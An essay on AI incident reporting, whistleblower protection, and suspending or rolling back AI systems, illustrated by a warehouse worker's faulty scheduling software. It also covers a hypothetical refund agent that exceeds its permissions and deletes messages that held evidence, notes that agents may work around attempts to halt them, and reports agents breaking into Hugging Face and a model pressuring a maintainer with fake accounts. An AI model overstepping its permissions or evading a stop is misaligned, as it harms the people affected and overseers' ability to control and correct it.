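*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) recommends linking AI incident reports to usage data for each system and to specific corrective measures. It notes that incident reporting in healthcare works best when standard corrective actions follow. This could be fairly simple for Marta's software, because the provider knows how many rotas the software produces each week. An authority could calculate reports per 100,000 rotas, compare scheduling products, and require a system review of any product with, say, three times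 the usual rate.

A product can draw three times the usual rate of reports without being faulty. One used in unionized warehouses, for example, may attract more reports because the union hands out the form. It therefore makes sense to start with a cheap check, such as reading 30 of the reports, before anyone pays for a full review.

### Reports by employees

People inside a company often know about a fault long before anyone outside does, and they risk more by reporting it. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 to breaches of the Act. The directive forbids employers to punish workers who report a breach through the proper channels and have reasonable grounds to believe the report is true. An employer that fires someone after a report has to prove that it had another reason.

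The directive also covers breaches of data protection law, so Marta can use it now. A private employer with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel. The employer must acknowledge her report within seven days, follow up diligently, and tell her what it has done within three months of the acknowledgement. Following up means assessing whether the allegation is accurate and, where relevant, dealing with the breach. National laws may require purely personal grievances to go through a different procedure, so Marta should report that the software records false absences for everyone who swaps shifts, and give her own two false absences as examples.

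This comes closer to a right to a system review than anything in Article 73, although the employer still runs the check. Marta could also report directly to the competent authority, which has a similar duty to follow up. She has these rights because she works at the warehouse, so a welfare claimant or bank customer with the same evidence would not have them.

The AI Office's whistleblower tool is narrower, but an engineer at an AI company may value its anonymity more than the right to sue after losing their job.

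California's SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or managers and certain colleagues. LawAI points out that the law doesn't protect outside organizations that evaluate the models, and that what a report will lead to is unclear.

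Outside evaluators are also missing from SB 53's list of people whom employees may safely tell. If one of these employees warns an independent AI testing group about a danger, and the company fires the employee for sharing confidential information, SB 53 might offer no protection, even if the danger was real.

The company might have a fair complaint too, since someone can raise a real safety concern and reveal a trade secret in the same message. Legislators could add independent evaluators to the list, perhaps on condition that they keep trade secrets confidential.

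### Confidential or public

The dispute over how to design incident-reporting systems is mostly about who gets to read the reports. Supporters of confidentiality argue that people report more when doing so can't hurt them. UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) quotes Laseter's warning that rules that unintentionally discourage voluntary reporting could leave both government and industry less informed.

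Aviation is a strong example of incident reporting. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of safety problems from American pilots, air traffic controllers and others. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days, the aviation regulator generally won't impose a penalty, unless there was a crash or a crime. NASA has received more than two million reports. Confidentiality may not explain the number, because the waived penalty is itself a strong incentive to report.

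The argument against keeping incident reports secret is that affected people can't act on them. From the late 1990s, the FDA let some medical device manufacturers report certain known problems in unpublished summaries. Kaiser Health News revealed in 2019 that manufacturers had reported at least 1.1 million incidents this way since 2016. For surgical staplers, the public database showed 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions in 2016, while the hidden one contained nearly 10,000 malfunctions. Surgeons who checked the public database would have concluded that staplers rarely failed. The FDA ended the program in 2019 and released the data.

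California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and CalMatters (2025) reports that even legislators may receive versions with trade secrets removed. From 2027, the state will publish an annual summary with anonymized, combined figures. A hospital that uses one of the models could learn from the summary that there were nine critical incidents, but not whether any involved that model.

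Rules that treat the reporter's name and the product's name separately avoid much of this conflict. NASA removes the names of pilots and airlines from the reports it publishes but keeps the type of aircraft, so that others who fly it can learn from the problem. Pilots can feel safe reporting even when the aircraft is named. Companies are a harder case because the product's name is what they would like to hide. They might stop reporting to a voluntary system that published product names. A mandatory system can publish them and fine companies that don't report, provided it also takes reports from workers and customers and can detect when a company has stopped reporting.

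A published report can identify someone even if it leaves out her name. If Marta was the only worker at her warehouse who swapped shifts in March, a report about swaps that month would identify her to her manager. The authority could wait to publish until it had received reports of the same fault from several warehouses, and leave out dates and places. It could then report that a named version of the software records approved swaps as absences, which would reveal nothing about Marta but would let workers at the other 49 warehouses check their own records.

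## Getting a system suspended or rolled back

Suppose workers at the other 49 warehouses check their records and find false absences too. The provider agrees to a review, which will take weeks. At Marta's warehouse alone, the fault costs workers about €4,000 a week, so they want someone to stop it in the meantime. What they should ask for depends on what the warehouse can switch off.

| What stops | At Marta's warehouse | What carries on |
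|---|---|---|
| One use | The score no longer affects bonuses | The score still decides who gets shifts |
| One feature | The software stops calculating the score | The software still draws up the rota |
| One version | The warehouse reinstalls January's release | The score, calculated the old way |
| One permission | The software can propose a rota but not post it | The score, with a supervisor checking the results |
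| The whole system | The supervisor uses a spreadsheet | Nothing |

The best choice is usually the narrowest measure that ends the harm. Reinstalling January's release helps only if a later update introduced the fault, and protecting bonuses doesn't protect Marta's hours. Stopping the use of the score would address both problems.

Regulators have used both limited restrictions and full suspensions. In December 2023, the US road safety agency had Tesla recall two million cars over their Autosteer feature. According to *The Law of Stop*, the recall was a software update that added warnings and restrictions, and every car stayed on the road. Two months earlier, California had suspended all of Cruise's driverless taxi permits after one of the company's taxis dragged a pedestrian.

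An operator that can't suspend a system for only some users, or turn off only some features, may have to withdraw it entirely. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. A buyer can reduce this risk by requiring the provider to keep earlier versions available and to make it possible to turn features off separately. In its 2022 internal standard, Microsoft tells its developers to describe how they would roll a system back or turn features off, and how long each would take to reach every user.

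A regulator can also order a company to destroy a model. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app, delete face recognition models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent, and the data behind them. Models are easy to copy, and outsiders can't readily confirm that a company has deleted every copy, so the order relied on Everalbum's sworn statement.

### What a rollback leaves behind

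A rollback changes what the software does next but doesn't correct existing records, so someone has to correct those too. If the warehouse reinstalls January's release, Marta's two false absences will still be in her attendance record. The score covers the past twelve weeks, so the old version will keep marking her down until the absences are more than twelve weeks old.

Other people may also have acted on the score. Suppose the warehouse refused to renew a temporary worker's contract in April because of a low score, then hired a replacement. Correcting the score in June won't give the first worker the job back, and dismissing the replacement would be unfair. Lost bonuses are easier to put right, but repaying them may not cover the late fee a worker was charged for missing the rent in March. In the Robodebt case, the Australian government agreed to further compensation almost six years after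 it stopped using the unlawful method to raise debts.

Workers who ask for a stop should therefore also ask for a list of every decision that relied on a false absence. The warehouse can't produce that list without its logs, so it should copy them before anyone changes the software. *The Law of Stop* surveys 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and finds only one that even partly requires keeping records in this way. That one, a Chinese regulation, makes providers of humanlike chatbots store the relevant records when they limit or stop a service over a major security threat.

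### Four questions about any stop

*The Law of Stop*, by the law professor Oren Perez, asks four questions about any power to stop a machine: what can be stopped, who may stop it, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts. These questions are easy to answer for the red button beside an escalator. Anyone present who sees danger may stop the escalator, and they don't need to be an expert.

Even an easy way to stop a system can fail if nobody uses it. In February 2026, an escalator at a station near Boston caught a man's clothing and trapped him. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders about the stop buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

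The EU's AI Act gives these answers for high-risk systems:

| Provision | What can be stopped | Who may stop it | On what evidence | Whose knowledge counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14(4)(e) | The running system, which must halt in a safe state | The person assigned to oversee it | Not stated | The overseer's |
| Article 26(5) | The deployer's own use | The deployer, which must suspend | Reason to consider that use under the instructions may present a risk | The deployer's, guided by the provider's instructions |
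| Article 79 | Sale and use of a system that breaches the Act | The market surveillance authority, if the operator doesn't act | A finding of risk and breach | The authority's |
| Article 82 | Whatever makes a lawful system risky | The operator, on the authority's orders | A finding that the system is still a risk to health, safety, rights or other public interests | The authority's, after consulting a body that protects fundamental rights |

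Article 14 requires the provider to build in a stop button or something similar, but no provision specifies when the overseer must press it, and no authority may press it for them. Authorities must instead use their powers over products on the market. These powers cover software that is already installed, because the Act defines a recall to include disabling a system in use.

Under Article 26(5), the deployer decides whether it has reason to suspend a system that may be saving it money. The duty to suspend also applies only when the deployer uses the system according to the provider's instructions. If the provider built the score to predict staffing gaps and the warehouse uses it to set bonuses, the warehouse may be breaking its separate duty to follow the instructions, but Article 26(5) may not require it to suspend the system.

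Articles 79 and 82 of the EU AI Act differ in whether one country's restriction extends to the others. Article 79 covers systems that breach the Act. If one country restricts such a system and the European Commission finds the measure justified, every member state must restrict it too. Article 82 covers systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous. For these, the Commission can only rule on the national measure and propose others. A Dutch authority might therefore protect Dutch workers from a lawful but harmful product that remains on sale in Belgium.

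Under Article 20 of the EU AI Act, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaches the Act must correct, disable, withdraw or recall the system. Article 93 lets the Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The deployer's duty to suspend a system and the provider's duty to build in a way to stop it are among the rules postponed until at least December 2027. Articles 79 and 82 formally apply already, but under the Commission's interpretation no system yet counts as high-risk, so Article 82 does not yet cover any system.

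Marta can send her evidence to the warehouse and the authority, but none of these provisions lets her stop the system. Perez proposes that when a deployer submits credible evidence, the authority should have to evaluate the system, decide by a deadline whether to act, and give its reasons. I see no reason to limit this to deployers, since matching reports from people at 50 warehouses would be at least as good as one company's suspicion.

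Most other countries offer less. Only seven of the 40 instruments in the survey contain a binding requirement to stop anything, and only those of the EU, South Korea and Vietnam apply to a system that is already running. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown, but only to prevent imminent harm to someone's life or body.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

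Perez also tried to measure how often AI systems are stopped. He set aside 80 incidents from the May 2026 contents of the AI Incident Database to develop his method, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently code the other 1,400. He then excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm.

Of the remaining 1,213 incidents, 972, or 80%, involved no stop. The other 241 break down like this:

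| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A company or other organization withdrew it | 76 | 32% |
| A government agency ordered a stop | 58 | 24% |
| A court ordered a stop | 41 | 17% |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 | 14% |
| A built-in technical stop worked in time | 32 | 13% |

The first group includes Microsoft's withdrawal of its chatbot Tay in 2016, less than a day after it began posting racist messages. The court orders include one from 2022 against facial recognition in São Paulo's metro. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* reports that another court overturned that order the same year, so some of the stops counted in these figures may have been brief.

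The 80% includes some systems that were taken out of service, so it doesn't mean that four out of five harmful systems kept running. In 2016, a security robot at a California shopping mall knocked into a small child and continued its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the study counts the incident as "no stop" because the harm was already over. The study doesn't measure whether anyone prevented the next accident, which is the relevant question for many one-off accidents.

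Perez next asked what had prevented a stop. In 340 of the 972 cases, somebody could have stopped the system and didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either the legal authority (506 cases) or the technology (126 cases) was missing. He did not class a stop as impossible in any of the cases.

The results vary with how independently the system acted:

| Type of system | Incidents | Stopped | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
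|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool | 883 | 18% | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 210 | 23% | 34 | 25 |
| Agent (acts over several steps with little supervision) | 120 | 32% | 5 | 30 |

The higher stop rate for agents may reflect greater danger or greater caution. Most of the agents' incidents involved physical safety, and 23 of the 30 agents with missing technology were vehicles or robots, so we can infer little from these figures about software agents in offices. For economic harms like Marta's, legal authority was the missing element in 92% of the cases where something was missing. Her warehouse fits this pattern because it could turn off the score this afternoon, but nobody outside the company can force it to.

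The split between law and technology is the least secure result. Perez instructed the models to class deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as a legal gap, because victims mainly lacked a right to have it removed. Both models cited that rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. Without those cases, the legal share falls from 80% to 67%, so legal authority is still missing more often than technology, but by a much smaller margin.

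The two models' answers also matched less often than one would like. In 80% of incidents, they matched on what stopped the system, but random answers in the same proportions would have matched about 63% of the time. They matched in only 60% of incidents on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models' answers had matched and changed five of them. He settled most of the remaining disagreements against his own argument, and settling them the other way would raise the no-stop rate to 86%.

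COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend, shows why coders might disagree about feasibility. Perez counts it as a case of missing legal authority. But Wisconsin's highest court heard a challenge in 2016 and chose to let judges keep using the score, with warnings. A coder could equally conclude that the court had the authority and declined to use it.

The database also inflates the no-stop rate, because a stop that prevents harm rarely makes the news and so rarely becomes an entry. The study is good evidence that built-in switches account for few of the recorded stops, but weaker evidence of how often AI systems in general get stopped.

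### How organizations resist

Companies and other organizations themselves make the largest share of decisions to stop an AI system, so how they react to pressure matters. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Yulu Pi and colleagues traced 43 public challenges to AI. By my count from their table, public-interest groups took part in 31 of them, affected individuals in 26, groups of workers or professionals in 14 and regulators in 12. Affected individuals acted without any of these other groups in only two cases. In one, the person won compensation from an airline. In the other, a lawsuit over voice recordings at a McDonald's drive-through ended without a remedy.

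The organizations resisted in six ways, most of which Marta could meet at the warehouse:

| Form of resistance | Example from the study | What Marta might hear |
|---|---|---|
| Denying responsibility | Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity | "Talk to the provider" |
| Denying or playing down harm | A US eating disorder charity accused a user of inventing a complaint about its chatbot | "It's only two absences" |
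| Restricting challenges | Arkansas argued that people whose care it had cut must finish its own appeals before suing | "Raise it at your annual review" |
| Defending the system | Detroit's police chief blamed a wrongful arrest on poor police work, not on facial recognition | "It's fairer than a supervisor" |
| Secrecy | The insurer UnitedHealth tried to limit what patients suing it could learn about its algorithm | "The formula is confidential" |
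| Small or slow concessions | Arkansas made exceptions for individual claimants while resisting a wider audit | "We've fixed your rota" |

Some of these replies may be true. The police work in Detroit may well have been poor, and a score can be fairer than a supervisor who has favorites. The last reply is the greatest threat to a system review because it gives the complainant a reason to stop pursuing the complaint.

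Pi and colleagues highlight four challenges that succeeded within a year. Stanford's hospital abandoned a vaccine algorithm that had set aside only seven of the first 5,000 doses for its resident doctors. An eating disorder charity shut down its chatbot, which had been giving weight-loss tips, and a South Korean company suspended one that produced hate speech. The British government dropped an algorithm for grading exams. In all four cases, the harm was immediate, people could trace it to one institution's decision, the institution had an easy alternative, and publicity added pressure.

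These shared features are a plausible but untested explanation, since the study chose well-publicized cases for their variety. Google's work on drone footage for the Pentagon is a partial exception. About three months after the project became public in 2018, employee protests led Google to announce that it wouldn't renew the contract, but the employees were objecting to future uses and hadn't been harmed themselves.

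### Four days in August

The exam case shows how fast a rollback can be. In 2020, Britain cancelled A-levels, the exams that largely decide who gets into which university, because of the pandemic. Teachers in England predicted each student's grade and ranked the students in each subject. For most classes, the regulator's algorithm then set the grades mainly from the school's past results and assigned them by rank. An outstanding student at a school that had never produced a top grade was therefore unlikely to get one.

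Students received their results on 13 August. Almost 40% of the grades were lower than the teachers' predictions, and state schools fared worse than private ones. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, called the results "robust" and "dependable", while students protested and threatened to sue. On 17 August, the government gave everyone their teacher's grade, or the algorithm's if that was higher.

The alternative was unusually easy to adopt. The regulator already had the teachers' grades on file, and nobody's result went down, so the reversal created no new group of angry students. But some universities had already filled their courses, so some students who regained the grades they needed had to wait a year. The rollback also replaced one kind of error with another, because teachers had been generous. The share of A-level entries in England with an A or A* rose from about 25% in 2019 to 38%.

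Marta should therefore propose a replacement when she asks the manager to suspend the system. "Pay everyone last year's average bonus until the review is finished" is harder to refuse than "switch it off", because the manager doesn't have to work out an alternative before agreeing.

### A request that starts the clock

Most suspensions and rollbacks depend on an organization deciding to act. Under the US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, however, people can demand the removal of intimate images of themselves that a platform hosts without their consent, including images made with AI. They don't need to go to court. The platform must remove the image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a process for these requests, according to the US Federal Trade Commission's announcement (FTC, 2026).

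The Take It Down Act covers most websites and apps that host users' posts, and each violation can cost a platform $53,088, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) recommends ways to keep track of requests, such as giving each one a number and sending the victim updates. The FTC also runs a website where people can report platforms that don't comply.

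Reed Smith's *Covered platforms are you ready to take it down* warns companies that one complaint is enough to establish a violation if it shows that someone made a valid removal request and the image is still up. The victim doesn't need to explain how the image was made or show that the platform was careless.

This works because the remedy is narrow and the facts are usually easy to check. It also stops very little, since the app that generated the image can keep making others, and a slightly altered copy may not count as identical. The short deadline encourages platforms to delete material before checking whether the complaint is valid. The Act protects them from liability if they remove lawful material in good faith, and it gives the person who posted it no procedure for objecting. That risk seems acceptable for intimate images, but it would be much harder to justify for news reports or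 political posts.

Article 18 of the GDPR gives Marta a similar right that few people know about. If she disputes the accuracy of her data, she can have the warehouse restrict its use while it checks. The warehouse could store her two absences but generally couldn't use them to score her, and it would have to tell her before it started using them again. It must respond to her request without undue delay, normally within a month, which is much slower than 48 hours. The right covers only her own data, but if 100 colleagues who swap shifts made the same request, the warehouse might find it easier to pause the score for everyone.

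### Restarting

A suspension can end because someone has fixed the fault or because people have lost interest, and aviation has rules to prevent the latter. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. China grounded the model the day after the second crash, Europe a day later, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) the day after that, all before investigators had established the cause.

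The FAA's order gave no end date. Boeing had to change the software, pilots needed new training, and the FAA had to review and approve the changes. In November 2020, the FAA lifted the ban and published a list of corrections that airlines had to make to each aircraft before it flew again. *The Law of Stop* finds no AI rules that set out such a process, though Anthropic's two models returned in a similar way. Anthropic trained a filter to address the weakness that the government had pointed to, the government checked it, and access returned in stages by 1 July.

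Before Marta's warehouse turns the score back on, it could require the following:

- The provider explains the cause in writing and runs the corrected software on old records, including Marta's from March.
- The warehouse corrects the false absences, repays the bonuses, and reviews any contracts it refused to renew.
- Someone who neither built nor bought the software, such as the works council's expert, checks both and publishes the result.
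- One team uses the score for four weeks before everyone else, and a single false absence after an approved swap pauses it again.

The test on old records needs enough swaps to show that the error rate is low. If the corrected software handles 300 swaps without a false absence, and they are typical of future swaps, the true error rate is very probably below 1%. The same result with 30 swaps would rule out only rates above about 10%.

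The same conditions should apply to any replacement. After a court struck down the Arkansas algorithm that had cut disabled people's care, the state introduced another tool in 2019, and litigation continued until a settlement in 2023. If Marta's agreement names only the current product, the warehouse could buy a different one with the same swap rule.

### Stopping too soon and too late

The 737 MAX also shows how much harm a late stop can do. Regulators let the aircraft keep flying after the first crash, and 157 people died in the second, less than five months later. Grounding it too soon would have left airlines short of aircraft and passengers without flights, which is expensive but far easier to recover from.

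Shutting down a system can also kill people. In July 2013, a freight train carrying crude oil was parked overnight on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, a town in Quebec. Its engineer had set too few hand brakes, so the train also relied on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, following railway instructions. The air brakes slowly lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. Before a hospital's triage software or a welfare office's payment system is switched off, someone should find out what else depends on it.

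Suspensions can also be too broad. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A court blocked the order because it treated every rig as being as dangerous as the one that had failed. The government issued a second order with the same effect, rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

In Marta's warehouse, pausing the score is justified on much weaker evidence than switching off the whole system. If the fault is real, leaving the score on costs workers €4,000 a week. Suppose pausing it would cost €500 a week in supervisors' time. A pause is then worthwhile if the chance that the fault is real exceeds 12.5%. Switching off the whole system would lose the €8,000 a month it saves, or about €1,850 a week, so the chance would have to exceed about 46%.

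The case for a pause also depends on how much of the harm can be put right later. It is weaker if the warehouse is certain to repay the bonuses, because waiting then does less harm. It is much stronger if the warehouse is about to use the score to decide whose contracts to renew.

A fast review of a decision to stop an AI system reduces the harm if that decision was wrong. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, a company ordered to shut down a dangerous system could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and would get an answer within five days. The order would stay in force during the review. Perez adds that emergency orders should expire unless the authority shows again that they are necessary.

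Courts often make the person who asks for an urgent halt bear the risk that the halt is a mistake. In England, a claimant who wants a temporary injunction normally has to promise to compensate the defendant if the court later decides it shouldn't have granted the injunction. Few warehouse workers could safely promise to cover €1,850 a week. German law exempts works councils from the equivalent liability when they enforce their rights under the Works Constitution Act, so if Marta works in Germany, it would be safer for her to let the council ask.

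## What changes when the system is an agent inside an organization

Marta's scheduling software produces a rota once a week, and her supervisor can hold it back while someone checks the score. An agent leaves less time for that. It pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools, such as an email account or a payment system, with limited human supervision. By the time someone complains, the payment has often gone through and the recipient has read the email.

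### How organizations use agents

Large companies are adopting agents fastest. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people conducted for the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June. Among respondents at organizations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organization had moved beyond piloting agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organizations, the share stayed at about 22%.

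Agents are still uncommon in any one kind of work. A summary of the same survey, IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, gives 12% for IT, 11% for knowledge management, 10% for software engineering and 3% for manufacturing. Agents often do routine office work. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which collected 306 survey responses and 20 case studies, includes agents that process insurance claims, help customer care staff and handle human resources tasks. The people with the most at stake, such as a policyholder waiting for a payment, are often not the ones using the agent.

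Most businesses are probably further behind in adopting AI than McKinsey's respondents, nearly nine in ten of whom said their organization regularly used some kind of AI. *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026*, from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (2026), is based on phone interviews with a representative sample of 3,503 UK businesses. Only 32% used any AI, up from 16% a year before, according to Ingham's *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (2026). Adoption figures also depend on what a survey asks. In a survey by Genpact, which sells AI services, 79% of respondents reported agents in production, but only 20% said their organization used them broadly and consistently, according to EconoTimes' *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking* (2026).

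Companies disagree about how much an agent should do unsupervised. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports an August survey of organizations that deploy autonomous agents. In 56% of them, agents could make certain changes to live systems after automated checks alone, or would be able to within a year, down from 75% in July. The drop may partly reflect differences in which organizations answered each month.

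### A Tuesday with the refund agent

Suppose the company that runs Marta's warehouse sells kitchenware online and has installed an agent to handle refunds and write to suppliers. The agent can read orders, pay refunds, edit records and send messages. Its emails to suppliers go out from the purchasing clerk's account. On one Tuesday, it does the following:

| Time | What the agent does | Who is affected | What that person sees |
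|---|---|---|---|
| 08:10 | Refunds €60 for a cracked baking dish and records a packing error | Marta, who packed the dish | Nothing, unless she asks for her record |
| 09:40 | Refuses a €45 refund for a missing pan because the courier's record shows that a neighbor took it in | The customer | A polite refusal |
| 09:41 | Texts the neighbor to ask for the pan | The neighbor | A message that more or less accuses them of theft |
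| 11:15 | Counts 14 cracked dishes this month, deducts €840 from the supplier's invoice and cancels the next order | A small pottery | An email signed by the purchasing clerk |
| 16:30 | Deletes 212 old messages to free up storage | Anyone who needed them as evidence | Nothing |

The dish from 08:10 is one of the 14, so the agent has blamed both Marta and the pottery for the same crack. Neither can discover this alone, because Marta doesn't get the pottery's email and the pottery can't see Marta's record.

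Marta has an employment contract, the customer accepted the shop's terms, and the pottery has a supply contract. The neighbor never agreed to deal with the company and never had the pan, which the courier left in the wrong street. Suppliers will hold the purchasing clerk responsible for emails the clerk never wrote.

### Nothing obvious to contest

The pottery has lost €840 and an order, but it would struggle to name the decision that caused these losses. The agent judged 14 photos, attributed the cracks to the product, added them up, changed an invoice and canceled an order. A reviewer who checks only the last two steps will find 14 cracked dishes and approve the result.

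The rights to contest a decision are of little use in this case. Article 22 of the GDPR protects only individuals, so a pottery that trades as a company can't use it, and a refused €45 refund is probably too small to count as a significant effect. Handling refunds isn't on the AI Act's high-risk list, so the customer has no right to an explanation under Article 86.

Evaluating workers is on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, which could give Marta better rights than anyone else in the table. The provider would reply that it sold an agent for handling refunds. From December 2027, Article 25 covers this case by giving the provider's duties to any company that puts an ordinary system to a high-risk use. But someone would first have to notice that the refund agent has been evaluating packers.

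The pottery's best option is to dispute the deduction under its supply contract, a remedy that long predates AI and doesn't require proving anything about software. If it wins, the company pays back €840, but nobody has to review the agent.

### An email signed by someone else

When the pottery phones the purchasing clerk, the clerk has never heard of the deduction and may assume a colleague made it. The complaint then goes to the accounts department, which sees a correct total. Neither the pottery nor the staff it speaks to know that they should check the agent's log.

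Since August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to make sure that people are told when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious. This should help the customer, and probably the neighbor and the pottery, but not Marta, who never communicates with the agent.

A person who knows that an agent was responsible still has to identify what it did. Shi and DiFranzo point out in *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) that the person who gives an agent its permissions is often not the one who needs a remedy. They suggest giving each consequential action an identifier that an affected person can quote without seeing the internal log. If the pottery's email included an identifier, the clerk could find the 14 refunds behind the email in a minute. Marta's packing error would need an identifier too, or she would have nothing to quote.

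### Four companies and one fault

One firm may have developed the agent's model and another the software that connects the model to email and payments. A third runs the payment system, and the kitchenware company writes the agent's instructions and grants its permissions. If the model misread the photos, the first firm is at fault. If the agent lost track of which cracks it had already blamed on a packer, the second may be at fault. The kitchenware company may also be at fault if someone there told the agent to recover every refund from whoever was responsible. Each firm can honestly tell the pottery to take its complaint to one of the others.

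The same division makes an agent harder to stop. *The Law of Stop* warns that halting an agent at one point may leave its activity running elsewhere. The kitchenware company could switch the agent off at 11:20 and still underpay the pottery by €840 on Friday, because the payment system already has the new invoice. The article also warns that a sufficiently capable agent may work around attempts to halt it. A refund agent is unlikely to resist dramatically, but if someone blocks its email account, it might finish the job through the supplier's web form.

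### The agent that acted may be gone

Suppose the pottery's complaint takes three months. In that time, the company might edit the agent's instructions every week, change its permissions every month and receive two new versions of the model, about 18 changes in all. A reviewer who then shows the old photo to the current agent is testing a different system from the one the pottery complained about.

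Even an unchanged agent may give different answers to the same case. If it misjudges a particular photo one time in ten, a reviewer who reruns the case once will probably see nothing wrong. The reviewer would need 22 runs to have a 90% chance of seeing the error.

The agent also works much faster than any complaint procedure. Marta's software produced one rota a week, but an agent might handle 300 refund requests a day. If it wrongly refuses 2% of them, and the first of those customers complains at once and gets an answer a month later, it will have wrongly refused about 180 people by then.

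Restoring last month's version wouldn't unsend the text to the neighbor. The company can return the pottery's €840, but the pottery may already have sold the dishes cheaply to someone else. Shi and DiFranzo distinguish repairing this kind of harm from retrying a failed task, which developers often call error handling. An agent that sends the neighbor a second, politer text is only retrying the task.

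Deleting records does a different kind of damage because it destroys evidence. In one of the 212 deleted messages, the courier admitted that the pan had gone to the wrong street. If the company has no backup, a reviewer will find only the original delivery record and confirm in good faith that the neighbor has the pan.

### What developers publish about complaints

Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agents, of which 46 were research papers and the rest were sources such as technical documentation and engineering notes. They checked whether a reader could follow an agent's action from the permission behind it to a remedy for the person it harmed. For each document, one coder recorded whether it described a safeguard clearly, partially, unclearly or not at all. A general mention of human oversight didn't count as a clear checkpoint, and a feedback form with no stated review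 process didn't count as a way to contest an action.

The study breaks an action into seven stages. The table applies them to the pottery and gives the number of documents that clearly described each one.

| Stage | What it asks | In the pottery's case | Clear in (of 63) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Who authorized this, and how far? | The company allowed emails to suppliers and never considered deductions | 17 |
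| Action | Which step had the consequence? | The change to the invoice | 40 |
| Trace | What connects the request to the effect? | A log that only the company can read | 37 |
| Checkpoint | Where could someone have stopped it? | The clerk got a copy afterwards | 6 |
| Validation | Who checked it, and on what independent evidence? | The same model reread its own summary | 4 |
| Recovery | What can the company undo or make good? | The deduction, and perhaps the order | 2 |
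| Contestation | How does the pottery get a review? | By phoning a clerk who knows nothing about it | 1 |

The only document that clearly provided for contestation was a general proposal for designing AI that people can contest, not an account of a running agent, so it was slightly unusual in the collection. The coder found partial descriptions of recovery in 38 documents and of contestation in 28. These typically mentioned rollback or feedback without saying what the company could undo or who would respond.

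These counts are weak evidence of how companies treat complaints in practice. A paper on how an agent edits code wouldn't normally discuss refunds for third parties, and none of the 46 research papers clearly described a way to contest anything. A company may also have an excellent complaints desk that it never writes about. Shi and DiFranzo acknowledge both points, and they chose their documents for technical detail, so the sample isn't representative. There was only one coder, and a second could easily change some of the partial ratings, but would be unlikely to close the gap between 37 clear traces and one clear route to a review.

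The study found that 30 documents clearly recognized effects on third parties but seldom gave those people a procedure, which is its most useful finding for the neighbor. A better test would have people with genuine grievances complain to 50 companies that use agents, and count how many of those people reach someone who can find the action in question.

### Two outsiders in July 2026

Hugging Face, the platform whose systems OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026, was about as well equipped as an outsider can be. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it had a log of more than 17,000 events showing what the intruders did on its own machines. From this log, it could tell that an autonomous agent system was responsible and work out which passwords and keys the agents had reached.

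It closed the vulnerability, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and went to the police. But it didn't yet know which model had driven the agents or who operated them, so it couldn't complain to the operator or request the agents' instructions or logs. It could remove the agents from its own systems, but only their operator could stop them from attacking someone else.

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with other AI companies' commercial models, but those companies' filters blocked the requests because the requests contained real attack commands. It had to use a freely available model on its own computers instead. A small business in the same position might not have known how to do this.

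Hugging Face's users learned that something had happened when the company advised them to replace their access keys and check their accounts for unusual activity. The company was then still investigating whether the agents had reached any customer's data.

The other outsider maintained a software project and decided which code it accepted. That month, the UK AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access. According to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to the project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The institute says no harm resulted.

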